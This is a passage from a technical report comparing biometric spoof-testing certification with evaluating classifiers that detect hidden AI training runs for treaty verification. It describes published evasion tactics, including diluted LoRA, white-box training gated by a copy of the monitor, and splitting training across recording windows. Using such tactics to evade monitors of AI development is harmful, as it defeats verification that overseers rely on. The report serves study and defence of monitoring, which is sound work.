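The FIDO Alliance does not rate the attacker's knowledge of the product or access to it, because anyone can buy the device. It also does not separate identification from exploitation. It gives an attack the highest level that any single factor reaches, rather than adding up points. If a layman needed ten days to make a fake from a public photo with ordinary tools, the attack would count as Level C because of the time. The CEM's general table would give the same attack 2 points and rate it Basic.

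The difference matters because laboratories in the scheme test only Levels A and B. They choose six species from Level A and eight from Level B, and four of the eight must suit the device's technology. They enrol 15 people, make one fake per person for each species, and present each fake ten times. A full test uses 210 fakes and 2,100 presentations, or 150 presentations per species. Laboratories must also check that the fakes are good enough to count, for example by showing that they fool a similar device without spoof detection.

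| Certificate | Limit for each species | Accepted fakes allowed per species | Limit over all species |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 and 1+ (components) | 15% | 22 of 150 | none |
| BioLevel 2 and 2+ (components) | 7% | 10 of 150 | none |
| Face verification for identity checks | 7% | 10 of 150 | 4% (84 of 2,100) |

The limit on the average over all species applies in addition to the limit for each species. Earlier drafts were more lenient. One from January 2018 allowed a product to pass if it stayed under 20% for five of six Level A species and three of four Level B species, provided that no species exceeded 50%, so a device could have had one serious weakness at each level. According to a policy document from the FIDO Alliance (2024), the certification paperwork has included the IAPAR level, the threshold and the test environment since December 2021.

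### An example with three species

A hypothetical laboratory tests a fingerprint reader with three species.

| Species | Level | Presented | Accepted | IAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint printed on paper | A | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Gelatine cast | B | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Silicone cast coated with graphite | B | 150 | 24 | 16% |
| All three | | 450 | 27 | 6% |

The laboratory has to report 0% at Level A and 16% at Level B. The 16% exceeds both component limits, even though the average of 6% is below a limit of 7%. A thief who knew the results would use silicone and graphite every time. If the phone allowed five tries before asking for a PIN, and the tries were independent, his chance of success would be 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. A buyer who relied on the average would expect 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%.

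Averaging over more species can hide a weakness further. A reader that accepted every fake of one species and rejected all the others in a full FIDO test would have an average acceptance rate of only 7.1%.

The result also depends on how the laboratory defines a species. If it had treated both casts as one species, the Level B rate would have been 27 of 300, or 9%, and the reader would have met the 15% limit. The FIDO Alliance prevents such merging by treating any change to a recipe as a new species. But this rule can also make a test look more varied than it is. Each make or model of printer counts as a separate species, so printouts from six printer models could in principle fill all the places at Level A. FIDO's biometric secretariat therefore has to approve the selection.

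### The rule of three

A reader that rejects all the fakes in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate for a species is *p* and the trials are independent, it will reject *n* fakes in a row with a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if a laboratory sees no misses in n trials, the true miss rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. The limit is therefore about 2% after 150 trials without a miss, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. At 80% confidence, which the FIDO Alliance uses for ordinary recognition errors, the limit is about 1.61/n.

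The bound weakens if the trials are not independent. In a FIDO test, the 150 presentations of a species come from only 15 people, with ten presentations of each fake. If each person's fake nearly always gives the same result, the test is closer to 15 trials than to 150, and the bound rises from 2% to about 20%.

The bound for each species has a 5% chance of being wrong, so with 14 species the chance that at least one bound is wrong may be about half. To have 95% confidence in all 14 at once, the laboratory could allow each bound only a fourteenth of that 5% chance, which would raise the limit for each species from 2% to almost 4%.

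For fakes, FIDO compares only the measured acceptance rate with the limit, whereas for false rejects it requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to be below the limit. A reader that accepts 10 of 150 fakes passes at 7%, though its true rate could be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence, even if the trials were independent. FIDO expects developers to aim well below the limits because results vary from one test to the next.

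Testing a device with known species, even many times, does not bound the success rate of an unknown one. If the device rejects every gelatine fake, that gives no information about a material that the laboratory did not try. According to ISO's testing standard, evaluators could easily define tens of thousands of fingerprint species from current materials by varying properties such as thickness, moisture and age. A proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its results would still not apply to new materials.

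The rule does not extend to the species themselves, because the laboratory has no way to draw them at random from everything attackers might use. If it could, a reader that withstood 14 species could perhaps be defeated by no more than about 3/14, or 21%, of all species. Even that result would give little assurance, because an attacker needs only one species from the 21%.

### Looking for unlisted fakes

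Common Criteria evaluations of biometric products use a separate kind of test for unlisted species (types of spoof). ISO/IEC 19989-3 (ISO, 2020) describes the procedure. Evaluators begin with functional testing, which is statistical. They use standard species if a certification body or technical community has defined any, and compare the results with the maximum error rates in the developer's test documentation. They report the error rate for each species separately, and the highest rate is the main indicator.

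According to ISO, functional testing can show that weaknesses exist but cannot prove that there are none. Evaluators follow it with penetration testing, in which they must make fakes that are not on the standard list. They can vary the known recipes or invent new ones, using what they have learned about the design, and they do not have to collect statistics. They continue until their confidence matches the AVA_VAN level that the product claims.

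A fake that works 5% of the time can stay within the rate allowed in functional testing, but in penetration testing it shows that an attack is possible, and the evaluators have to rate the effort it takes. ISO's testing standard supports the stricter approach used in penetration testing, because any rate above zero proves that the fake can succeed, and a tester with more practice might raise the rate. The standard also warns that laboratories may not be able to reproduce each other's error rates.

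Fixed criteria can reduce such differences. Biometric iTC, the international group that writes Common Criteria requirements for biometric products, gives each of its evaluation activities for security functions an objective, a strategy and pass/fail criteria.

### Published results

Few evaluation results with error rates are public. Under FIDO's rules, the laboratory may give its report only to the developer and FIDO, and only the developer may pass it on to others.

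The test laboratory iBeta describes its Level 1 test of a spoof detector in *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison* (2022). The test used ten people, six species (types of fake) and 900 presentations, and a product failed if it accepted a single fake. Materials could cost up to 30 dollars per species, and typical fakes were photographs, paper masks and short videos on a phone or laptop. The project took four to six weeks. The Level 1 test of a complete system, which also has to match the face, used six people and 360 presentations.

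If the presentations were spread evenly, a pass in the 900-presentation test means no misses in 150 trials per species, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 2% on the miss rate for each species. For the complete system, the same calculation gives 5% from 60 trials. A detector that misses 1% of one species and none of the others would still pass the zero-tolerance test 22% of the time (0.99¹⁵⁰). If its developer could take the test three times, the chance of at least one pass would rise to about 53%. To prevent this, a certification body would have to count the failed attempts as well.

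ID R&D reports that its product IDLive Face achieved a perfect score in iBeta's Level 2 test. This is the company's own claim, and developers whose products fail have little reason to publish their results, so the few public results look better than the field as a whole. Schuckers (2025), in slides that refer to the field's public competitions, concludes that academic and commercial algorithms are improving but that spoof detection "is still not a solved problem".

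### What carries over to a workload classifier

Disguises can be grouped by recipe, as fakes are. A laboratory could run each kind of disguise many times, measure its miss rate, and report the highest rate at each level of attack potential. One minus that rate would be the lowest detection rate among the kinds of disguise tried.

Several of the testing rules would also transfer to workload classifiers. The FIDO Alliance requires the developer to fix the detection threshold before the test and to use the same threshold for genuine users and fakes. Without such a rule, a classifier's supplier could report its miss rate at a sensitive setting and its false alarm rate at a tolerant one. Just as a fake must be shown to be good enough to count, a laboratory should confirm that a disguised run still trains a useful model. Otherwise the classifier could earn credit for catching disguises that no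 cheater would use.

A certificate would need renewing when the equipment changes. According to ISO's testing standard, even slight changes in hardware or software could make earlier measurements of a spoof detector useless. A new generation of AI chips would change the telemetry at least as much.

### Where the comparison fails

Well before the test, FIDO laboratories tell the developer which recipes and materials they will use. That is reasonable for phone makers, whose customers benefit if they fix a known weakness. Under a treaty, advance notice would have the same weaknesses as a fixed list of disguises.

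The FIDO programme also does not test Level C attacks, in which experts work for weeks with special equipment. A government trying to hide a training run would probably start at that level. Biometric certifiers have measured error rates for laymen and proficient attackers but have much less experience measuring them for stronger ones.

Species are also easier to define for fingers than for computing. A recipe for a silicone finger has a fixed list of materials, but a workload disguise may have settings that the operator can adjust continuously, such as how much genuine inference to mix in. An attacker who has the classifier's internals could tune these settings until the classifier no longer raises an alarm. The laboratory would have to find the most effective settings for each disguise before counting misses, because an untuned disguise would make the classifier look better than it is.

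Spoof tests assume that the sensor reports what it measures, and ISO's testing standard covers only attacks that take place at the capture device. An attacker can also insert recorded or synthetic video into the data stream after the camera, which the industry calls an injection attack. The FIDO Alliance's face verification programme requires developers to document their protections against injection, but the laboratory checks only the documents. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies digital identity services, added criteria for detecting injection after the US standards agency NIST included injection in its guidelines. A host state that controls the chips' software could similarly send inspectors false telemetry, and no test of disguised workloads would reveal it.

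Testing a classifier takes far more time and hardware than testing a biometric device. A presentation to a biometric device should take no more than 30 seconds, so the 2,100 presentations of a FIDO test need at most about 18 hours of device time. A training run above a treaty limit could occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A laboratory would have to test small or short runs and argue that large ones behave the same way. Cutting one long run into 150 pieces would not give 150 independent trials, because a classifier that misses the disguise in one hour will probably miss it in the next.

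A failed attack also has worse consequences for the attacker under a treaty. A thief whose fake finger fails can try again until the phone asks for a PIN, whereas a host state whose disguise fails may face an inspection. The state might not risk a disguise that works only 16% of the time, so a treaty could perhaps accept a higher miss rate than FIDO does. This advantage disappears if the state obtains a copy of the classifier, because it can then rehearse on its own chips until a disguise works reliably. ISO considers it valid to assume that attackers of unknown skill always present the best possible fake, and a treaty laboratory would have to assume the same about disguises.

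## What adversarial tests of workload classifiers have found

In 2026, two research teams disguised training runs on AI chips and measured how often a classifier still recognised them. One team's classifier used telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself, and the other's used a current probe around the chip's power cables. A third team examined what an inspector can measure without trusting the chip or the computer that controls it. The experiments produced error rates for classifiers facing a cheater, but the researchers did not set out to rate how much effort each disguise took.

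### Held-out tests

A classifier learns from labelled recordings of training, inference and other work. Testing it on very similar recordings will overstate how well it works in use. In a held-out test, researchers remove one group of recordings before they fit the classifier, then test it only on that group. The group can be a single run, a type of chip, an AI model or a kind of disguise. A classifier that scores well on held-out chips may still score badly on held-out disguises.

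Tests on held-out disguises, which the classifier was not trained on, matter most for a treaty because a cheater would avoid the known ones. Researchers train the classifier on honest recordings and every disguise except one, count how often it flags the omitted disguise, and repeat this for each of the others.

### Five rounds against telemetry

Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari describe the larger experiment in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They recorded nine readings per second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier, a random forest, combines the votes of several hundred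 decision trees to label each 30-second stretch of a recording.

The classifier labelled 98.2% of the stretches correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the permitted work. At that rate, a chip that did only permitted work would trigger about 88 false alarms a day if inspectors checked it every 30 seconds. Inspectors could raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but they would then miss more training.

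The 98.2% comes from held-out runs, but the classifier had usually learned from other runs that used the same disguise. The figure therefore measures its performance against methods the inspectors already know.

Rahman and Tajdari tested how the classifier copes with new disguises by acting as both attacker and defender for five rounds. In each round they designed disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then refitted it with the new recordings. They ended with 20 families of disguise, each containing one or more variants of the same idea. In the fifth round they attacked with white-box access, meaning they could study the classifier's internals.

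| Round | Detection by the classifier before refitting | After refitting, with the disguise included | After refitting, with the disguise held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, white-box | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

Every round produced at least one disguise that the existing classifier often missed, and refitting it on recordings of that disguise always corrected the problem. A treaty body could refit only after it obtained such recordings, which a cheater would not supply. The held-out column is therefore the more realistic estimate of how a classifier would perform against a new disguise.

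The classifier's average detection rate was 95.2% across the 18 held-out families from the first four rounds, or 92.2% with the two white-box families included. Its rate was below 90% for five of the 20 families (87.4%, 87.3%, 80.4%, 59.1% and 42.6%), and a cheater would choose from these five.

The 59.1% score is for a disguise from the first round, when the testers had no access to the classifier's internals. This disguise was harder to detect than one of the two white-box families, so attackers with more access did not always do better. This matters for a rating scale, which assumes that greater knowledge and skill make an attack more likely to succeed. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether the classifier in these tests learned from all the other families or only from those in the same and earlier rounds. If it learned only from those, the low score may partly reflect how few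 disguises it had seen.

The high scores for training spread over several chips also call for some caution. The classifier caught each of these four families at least 99.6% of the time when it was held out. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the data that chips must exchange when they train a model together, which leaves a recognisable pattern. But the four families appear to be extensions of two disguises from the third round, which the classifier had learned from. As with species of fake fingers, counting close relatives as separate kinds makes a test look more demanding. Holding out a whole type of technique at once would have been a stricter test.

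### What the white-box figures mean

The testers had studied the classifier from the fourth round, and the 43–87% range is how often a refitted version detected them. Against the version they had studied, they escaped detection up to 94% of the time, so the range is not the detection rate against an attacker who has the classifier.

A host state with the current copy of the classifier could do as well as the testers did before refitting, while one with an old copy would be in roughly the position they were in afterward. Rahman and Tajdari compare the white-box round to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier, which they call a disaster scenario. A joint laboratory could expose the classifier to the host state without theft.

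The paper leaves open whether an attacker with access to the classifier's internals can always evade it. The researchers ran only one white-box round, and the family with the lowest detection rate had three variants. More rounds would show whether the classifier becomes harder to evade in general or only learns to catch each disguise after it appears.

### A probe on the power cable

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp clamped a probe around the auxiliary power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current about 10 million times per second in five-second recordings. They made 930 recordings of undisguised workloads, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They then tried four disguises on each of the 17 models and recorded each combination ten times, for a total of 680 recordings.

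On the honest recordings, the classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on held-out models. Reducing the sampling rate 256-fold lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, so a treaty body might be able to use much simpler recording equipment.

To test the disguises, Gargiulo and Kulp trained three versions of the classifier. The first was trained only on recordings of undisguised workloads. The second was also trained on three of the four disguises, then tested on the fourth. The third was trained on all four disguises, then tested on a model that was not in its training data.

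| Recordings of training | Fitted to honest recordings only | Disguise held out | Model held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three easier disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

These ranges are 95% confidence intervals that allow for differences between the 17 models, so the 48–88% is the uncertainty in one average. The 43% and 87% in the telemetry study are the averages for its two white-box families. The similarity of the two ranges therefore does not show that the classifiers performed equally well. In both experiments, though, the hardest disguise to detect was a form of diluted LoRA.

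Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results with the telemetry study and give its average on held-out disguises as 98.2%, but that is the study's overall accuracy. The correct average is 92.2%.

After the classifier did poorly on diluted LoRA, the researchers added a "rescue rule". The classifier had judged each recording as a whole, and the rule looks for one brief event that is typical of training. With the rule, detection rose from 48–88% to 98–100%. The higher figure is not a held-out result because the researchers designed the rule for this disguise, even though they had not trained the classifier on recordings of it.

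They set the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on their honest recordings. When they set it on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest, it caused extra false alarms. They did not test the rule against an operator who knew about it and tried to evade it. A laboratory that received a classifier with such a rule would have to run that test first.

### Why a new disguise was harder than a new model

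Classifiers performed well on unfamiliar models and chips. The probe classifier detected 86–100% of the recordings of diluted LoRA when it had not been trained on the model, but only 48–88% when it had not been trained on the disguise. The telemetry classifier, trained on eight types of chip and tested on the ninth, was at least 99.4% accurate whichever type was left out.

The difference probably arises because training repeats the same three steps on any model or chip. The model computes an output, the software calculates how each weight should change, and the optimizer updates the weights. Inference needs only the first step. Both teams used measurements that capture this pattern instead of absolute power levels, which vary between chips. Gargiulo and Kulp used 30 measurements that don't depend on signal strength, and Rahman and Tajdari removed absolute levels from the stage that separates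 training from inference.

Developers choose models and chips for performance, so any effect on the classifier is accidental, while testers choose disguises to alter the pattern it relies on. Adding more models to the training data therefore does little to prepare a classifier for a new disguise.

The evidence that classifiers transfer easily is also limited. The probe study used one H200 and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest models. In the telemetry study, a classifier fitted to a single type of consumer chip was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips, so the good results depend on fitting it to varied hardware.

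In a later experiment, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to his own recordings from an H200. The version fitted to disguises caught all three hidden training runs, but it also flagged every stretch of honest prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. The version fitted only to honest work flagged 2.4% of the prefill but completely missed one of the hidden runs. His model was much smaller and his recording equipment differed, so the result does not contradict the original study, but it shows that a laboratory cannot assume a classifier's error rates will hold with another team's equipment and software.

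### Learning only from permitted work

Inspectors could avoid the problem of unknown disguises by fitting a detector only to permitted work and treating everything else as suspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposed doing this using "signatures" of approved workloads. If a chip's activity matched no signature, inspectors could review the code. The paper noted that nobody knew how much a single workload's signature would vary.

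Kimpson tested the idea on 23.4 hours of recordings. He fitted a detector to idle time and two stages of inference, and it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. The period included less than half an hour of inference, which is too little to estimate how often the detector would raise false alarms in a busy data centre.

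The method depends on inspectors' reference recordings of permitted work. If an operator ran training during those recordings, the monitor could stop detecting training without any sign of a fault. In one of Kimpson's tests, detection of one hidden run fell from 100% to zero when training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. He recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and regularly run known training to check that the monitor detects it. Running only ordinary training would not reveal the fault, because the faulty monitor still flagged it.

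He also partly answers the question about variation. The signature of one stage of inference stayed stable over five days when the reference covered several sessions. But with a short reference recorded on one day, the detector flagged 29% of the same honest work on other days. The 99.9% is not comparable with the lowest figures in the other two studies, because the operator in these tests did not adapt his disguises to the detector and the tests left out diluted LoRA.

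### What the disguises cost

Disguising training usually slows it. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the throughput penalty as the share of training speed lost, in tokens (pieces of text) per second, compared with ordinary training of the full model. They give figures for four of the 17 models, ranging from 28.1% to 69.3%.

An operator who loses 28.1% of processing speed needs about 1.4 times as long to process the same data, or about 1.4 times as many chips if the work divides perfectly among them. An operator who loses 69.3% needs about 3.3 times as long. Whether a state would accept such a slowdown is a separate question.

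The penalties for diluted LoRA, the hardest disguise to detect, ranged from 33.8% for the largest of the four models to 69.3% for the smallest. If that trend continued, the penalty would be smaller for frontier models than for those in the experiment, but the largest model has a different internal design, which may explain its lower penalty. LoRA changes only a small part of a model, so an operator who disguised it successfully might still be unable to develop a new frontier model with it. The penalty counts the inference that conceals the training as lost time, but an operator with paying customers could conceal the training with their requests instead and lose less.

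In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show that a disguise can leave training speed unchanged but increase the computing needed to train a model. They simulated the power consumption of a whole data centre, as recorded by a trusted meter, and assumed that the operator knew the detector and its threshold. They tried eight disguises at 46 settings, and at 43 of these the detector caught at least 95% of the five-minute recordings. One disguise hid 55% of the recordings without slowing training, but when they tried it on a small language model, the model needed 267% more computing to reach the same quality. A refined version hid 73% of the recordings and needed 93% more computing.

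The detector caught more runs when it had more time. Within six hours it had flagged every run that used the first version, and within a day it had flagged 87% of those that used the refined version, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. These rates are predictions, because the power data came from a model rather than a real data centre. The harm to learning was measured in real training, though of a model with only 30 million parameters.

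A laboratory that measured only tokens per second would have found that this disguise carried no computing penalty. To find the actual penalty, it would need to train a model to a fixed quality with and without the disguise and compare the total computing used. Rahman and Tajdari give no comparable penalties. They argue that the remaining ways to hide are uneconomic for frontier training, but they leave the question of how much effort white-box attacks would take to future work.

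### Which sensors the results rely on

All the detection rates from telemetry assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari list three guarantees that the hardware would have to provide:

- The operator cannot tamper with the path by which the monitoring software reads the chip's counters.
- The chip signs the readings, so the operator cannot substitute invented ones or replay old ones from permitted work.
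- The hardware checks the monitoring software at start-up, so the operator cannot replace the classifier with a lenient version.

Without the first guarantee, an operator does not need to disguise a workload. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), tamper-resistant paths of this kind do not yet exist. A laboratory that rated only the disguises would therefore be rating a system that nobody can build yet.

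An outside probe does not rely on the chip's own reporting, but inspectors have to install and protect it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulation of a whole data centre also assumes that the operator has no large energy store between the chips and the meter. Such a store could smooth out the power draw without anyone touching the meter. Data centres may install similar equipment simply to protect the electricity grid from sudden changes in demand.

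Inspectors could look for disguised workloads by comparing a computer's power draw at the wall with the chip's reported power. Rahman and Tajdari measured wall power for a whole desktop computer during 49 workloads. Some disguises kept the rest of the computer so busy that the wall reading exceeded the chip's reported power by 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for undisguised AI and scientific work. The chip's telemetry did not show this extra activity.

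They also argue that energy limits what a cheater can hide, because training on a token takes about three times as much energy as inference on it. But an inspector who knows only the total energy does not know how efficiently the chip used it. Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that, in the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden computing equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It fell to 0.059 if inspectors could repeat the declared work and impose several other restrictions. Both figures assume a perfect meter that the operator cannot falsify.

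### Measuring without trust in the chip

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes four situations with different degrees of trust in the chip and the computer that controls it, and concentrates on the one in which the inspector trusts neither. The inspector sends the chip a computing puzzle and measures how long the correct answer takes. If other work is competing for the chip, the answer comes later.

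In one version, the inspector first fills 60 GB of the chip's memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable times for answers that depend on the data. On an Nvidia H100, the answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory rather than the chip's. A language model with 72 billion parameters could not fit in the chip's memory alongside the test data, so the delay revealed it. Three other kinds of puzzle run continuously and measure how busy particular parts of the chip are, but they use more power and slow down legitimate work.

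These tests can show that something else is using the chip, but they do not distinguish training from inference. Monfared and colleagues call the measurements heuristic indicators and do not claim full resistance to an adversary. They set no formal thresholds and give no false-positive or false-negative rates. An evaluation laboratory could try to defeat the puzzles, but they do not yet give it a training classifier to rate. A treaty might still use the puzzles to limit how much of a chip's memory an operator could use for undeclared work.

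### What the papers do not record

These three teams' papers do not appear to report how many hours people spent on each disguise or probe, what budget they had, or how experienced they were, so a laboratory could not calculate an attack-potential score from them alone. Rahman and Tajdari report about 117 hours of chip time, but that is how long the experiments ran, which could be much more or less than the time an engineer would need to devise the disguises.

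The papers give better information about equipment and access. Rahman and Tajdari list every type of chip they used, most of them rented from cloud companies, and say that the source code for their disguises is available. Someone could therefore repeat a disguise with little effort, which would give it a low exploitation score. The identification score depends mainly on working time and expertise, which the papers don't report.

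The attackers' knowledge is hard to determine from the division into external and white-box rounds, because the same researchers designed the disguises and the classifier. They aimed the disguises in every round at known weaknesses, and even in the first four rounds they knew more than an outsider with only public information. A treaty test would have to assign the two roles to different people, as Common Criteria does, before it could score the attackers' knowledge.

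It is also unclear how many ideas the testers tried and abandoned, so the list of 20 families is weak evidence of how thoroughly they searched. There was probably also a limit to the skill they needed, since Rahman and Tajdari wrote all their disguises with PyTorch, a widely used programming framework for AI, and did not test custom low-level code for the chips. They used no more than eight chips in one computer, far fewer than a training run above a treaty limit would need.

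Future testers could fill many of these gaps by recording, for each disguise, the hours worked, the qualifications of the people involved, the information and equipment they used, the chip time, and any failed attempts.

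## Applying the rating method to a workload classifier

Most of the figures that a rating needs are missing from the experiments on workload classifiers, so any worked rating must be hypothetical for now. The example below uses a disguise from a real experiment, but the effort needed to produce it is invented. It shows which decisions a laboratory would face and how much each one would change the result.

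### How other fields changed the table

The CEM allows its points to be adjusted, and several groups have done this for products that the general table fitted badly. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers devices such as payment terminals, whose casing has to resist or detect tampering. *Addendum to CEM* (Bergé, Furgel and colleagues, 2015), written for an EU-funded project, adapts the method to MILS systems, which run programs with different levels of trust on one computer and use a small operating-system core, the separation kernel, to keep them apart. In December 2025, PSA Certified released a public version of its attack methods for the chips in connected devices.

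All three groups started from an existing table. The security-box table rates the kind of copy the attacker needs as well as the number. A casing without its final software earns 1 point, a working device with test keys earns 2, and a device ready for service earns 4. Bergé and colleagues copied the points for time, expertise and knowledge from the security-box table, but rewrote the definition of an expert and wrote a new list of software tools. PSA Certified kept the smartcard points and dropped the factor for open samples.

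The groups also disagree about how many points each grade requires.

| Lowest score for each grade of resistance | Basic | Enhanced-Basic | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10 | 14 | 20 | 25 |
| Smartcards | 16 | 21 | 25 | 31 |
| Security boxes | 14 | 16 | 25 | 35 |
| MILS systems | 12 | 18 | 25 | 30 |

PSA Certified uses pass marks instead of these labels. A chip must resist every attack of up to 15 points at Level 2, 20 points at Level 3 and 24 points at Level 4. These marks match the smartcard boundaries for Basic, Enhanced-Basic and Moderate.

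Specialists set the boundaries and many of the definitions by judgement. ENISA credits its lists of equipment to a group of industry experts and expects to revise them from time to time. Such documents can also contain mistakes. The MILS document puts a score of 30 in both the Moderate and the High range, and its two equipment tables differ by a point for standard and specialised tools in the exploitation phase. Colleagues on an industry committee can correct such a mistake by email, but rival treaty parties might each insist on the reading that suited them, so they would need to test their table on many examples before signing it.

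### The five factors in a data centre

The CEM counts the time to carry out an attack as well as the time to develop it. Carrying out this attack means training a model, which can take months. A three-month run would add 10 points even if an engineer had found the disguise in an afternoon, and the classifier would seem stronger only because training is slow. The rules for security boxes instead count labour, at 8 hours to a day and 180 to a month, and divide unattended time by three. Ninety days of unattended training would still count as 720 hours, or four months of work. A table for classifiers would have to count only the work of developing and testing the disguise. The length of the run should go on a separate line of the certificate.

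A laboratory also has to decide when an attack has succeeded. If an attack depends on luck, PSA Certified counts the time until the attacker has an even chance of success. That threshold suits password guessing, where a wrong guess does the attacker little harm. A state that expected inspectors to catch half of its attempts would probably keep working on the disguise, so the protection profile should set a higher success rate. Under the security-box rules, an attack is incomplete until the attacker reaches the asset, even if he has defeated a security function. By that standard, a disguise that fools the classifier for five minutes would not be a complete attack unless the laboratory showed that the state could go on to finish the training run.

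The expertise levels need their own examples in each field. A security-box expert has professional experience with equipment such as milling or X-ray machines, while a separation-kernel expert knows particular chips, their assembly language and operating systems. For a workload classifier, a layman might be someone who can run a published training script. A proficient person might be an engineer who trains models professionally with standard tools, and an expert might design training software for large clusters or write low-level code for the chips. The "multiple experts" level would apply if one step needed a machine-learning researcher to keep the model learning and another needed a chip programmer to change the power draw.

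Knowledge of the target would mean knowledge of the classifier. The type of classifier and the readings it uses would probably be public, because the parties have to agree on what a monitor may measure. Test reports the parties share in confidence would be restricted, and the design notes of the treaty body's technical team would be sensitive. The fitted classifier, with its thresholds and the disguises in its training data, would be critical if only a few people could see it, but the security-box table has no critical level. Evaluators who say an attack needs closely guarded information must explain why the attacker could not replace it with more time and expertise.

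Access to the chips means little as a rating factor, because the host state owns them and can experiment for as long as it likes. PSA Certified provides a precedent for giving it no points. Its evaluators assume that attackers can already run their own code in the less protected part of the device, and score only the effort of getting from there into the protected part. Treaty evaluators could similarly assume that the host controls every machine in the building.

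A host without a copy of the classifier, however, does not see how it responds to each attempt. Bergé and colleagues describe a similar difference between software that anyone can install on a PC, where an attacker can experiment freely, and a specialised system that he can reach only while it is in service. Every experiment on the second kind of system risks discovery, as it would for a host that had to test its disguises on the live monitor. Evaluators would have to choose whether to count this difficulty under access or under knowledge, since it arises from the same secret.

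The price bands for equipment make even less sense. A few thousand AI chips cost far more than the 200,000 euros at which smartcard equipment becomes bespoke, so a disguised training run would receive the maximum equipment score. But the state bought the chips for its permitted work, and the CEM says that standard equipment may be part of the product, so on that reading the chips would add no points.

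Software tools are a better measure of what the state must still acquire. The MILS list rates an off-the-shelf debugger as standard, the same debugger with the attacker's own extensions as specialised, and a debugger the attacker wrote as bespoke. On this scale, a standard training framework that the operator adapted would be specialised, and a compiler that the operator wrote for the chips would be bespoke.

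If the host has the classifier and the host's tools count as standard, only time and expertise add points on the CEM scale. A disguise that took one expert six months would score 17 + 6 = 23, below the 25 needed to show resistance to High attackers. The classifier could reach that grade only if the work took an expert more than six months, or if it took five to six months and needed experts in different fields (17 + 8).

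Common Criteria also allows a protection profile to state the attacker's level on each factor, for example an expert with specialised equipment, instead of relying on a total. Parties to a treaty could assume that the host has the classifier and unlimited access, and leave evaluators to estimate only the time and skills an attack would require.

### The same disguise at 25 points and at 14

The hypothetical disguise follows a tactic from the white-box round of *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. The testers ran a copy of the classifier alongside their own training job. The job trained only while the copy put the probability of training below 0.30, and otherwise switched to other work. The classifier cut recordings into five-second stretches, so in another tactic the testers placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two stretches, filling less than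 half of each.

Suppose one expert takes a month to build such a controller. He adapts a standard training framework, which counts as a specialised tool, and rehearses on the host's own chips without risk of discovery. The disguise works only if he has a copy of the current classifier. In one case, the treaty body has limited access to the classifier to a handful of people. In the other, the host already has a copy, perhaps because the classifier runs on its premises or because the host's engineers took part in the evaluation.

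| Factor | Classifier secret | Classifier known to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: up to a month | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise: expert | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the classifier | critical: 11 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity: unlimited access | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment: specialised | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 14 |
| Strongest attacker resisted | High | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN levels the classifier still meets | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |

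If the disguise rates 25 points, it requires an attacker beyond High, so the classifier could keep an AVA_VAN.5 certificate despite it. If the disguise rates 14 points, the classifier has the second-lowest grade of resistance. The disguise works equally often in both cases. The 11-point difference reflects only how well the treaty body has kept a secret, and a leak would lower the classifier's resistance by two grades without any change to its code.

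Both totals sit exactly on a boundary, so small changes in judgement can move either of them.

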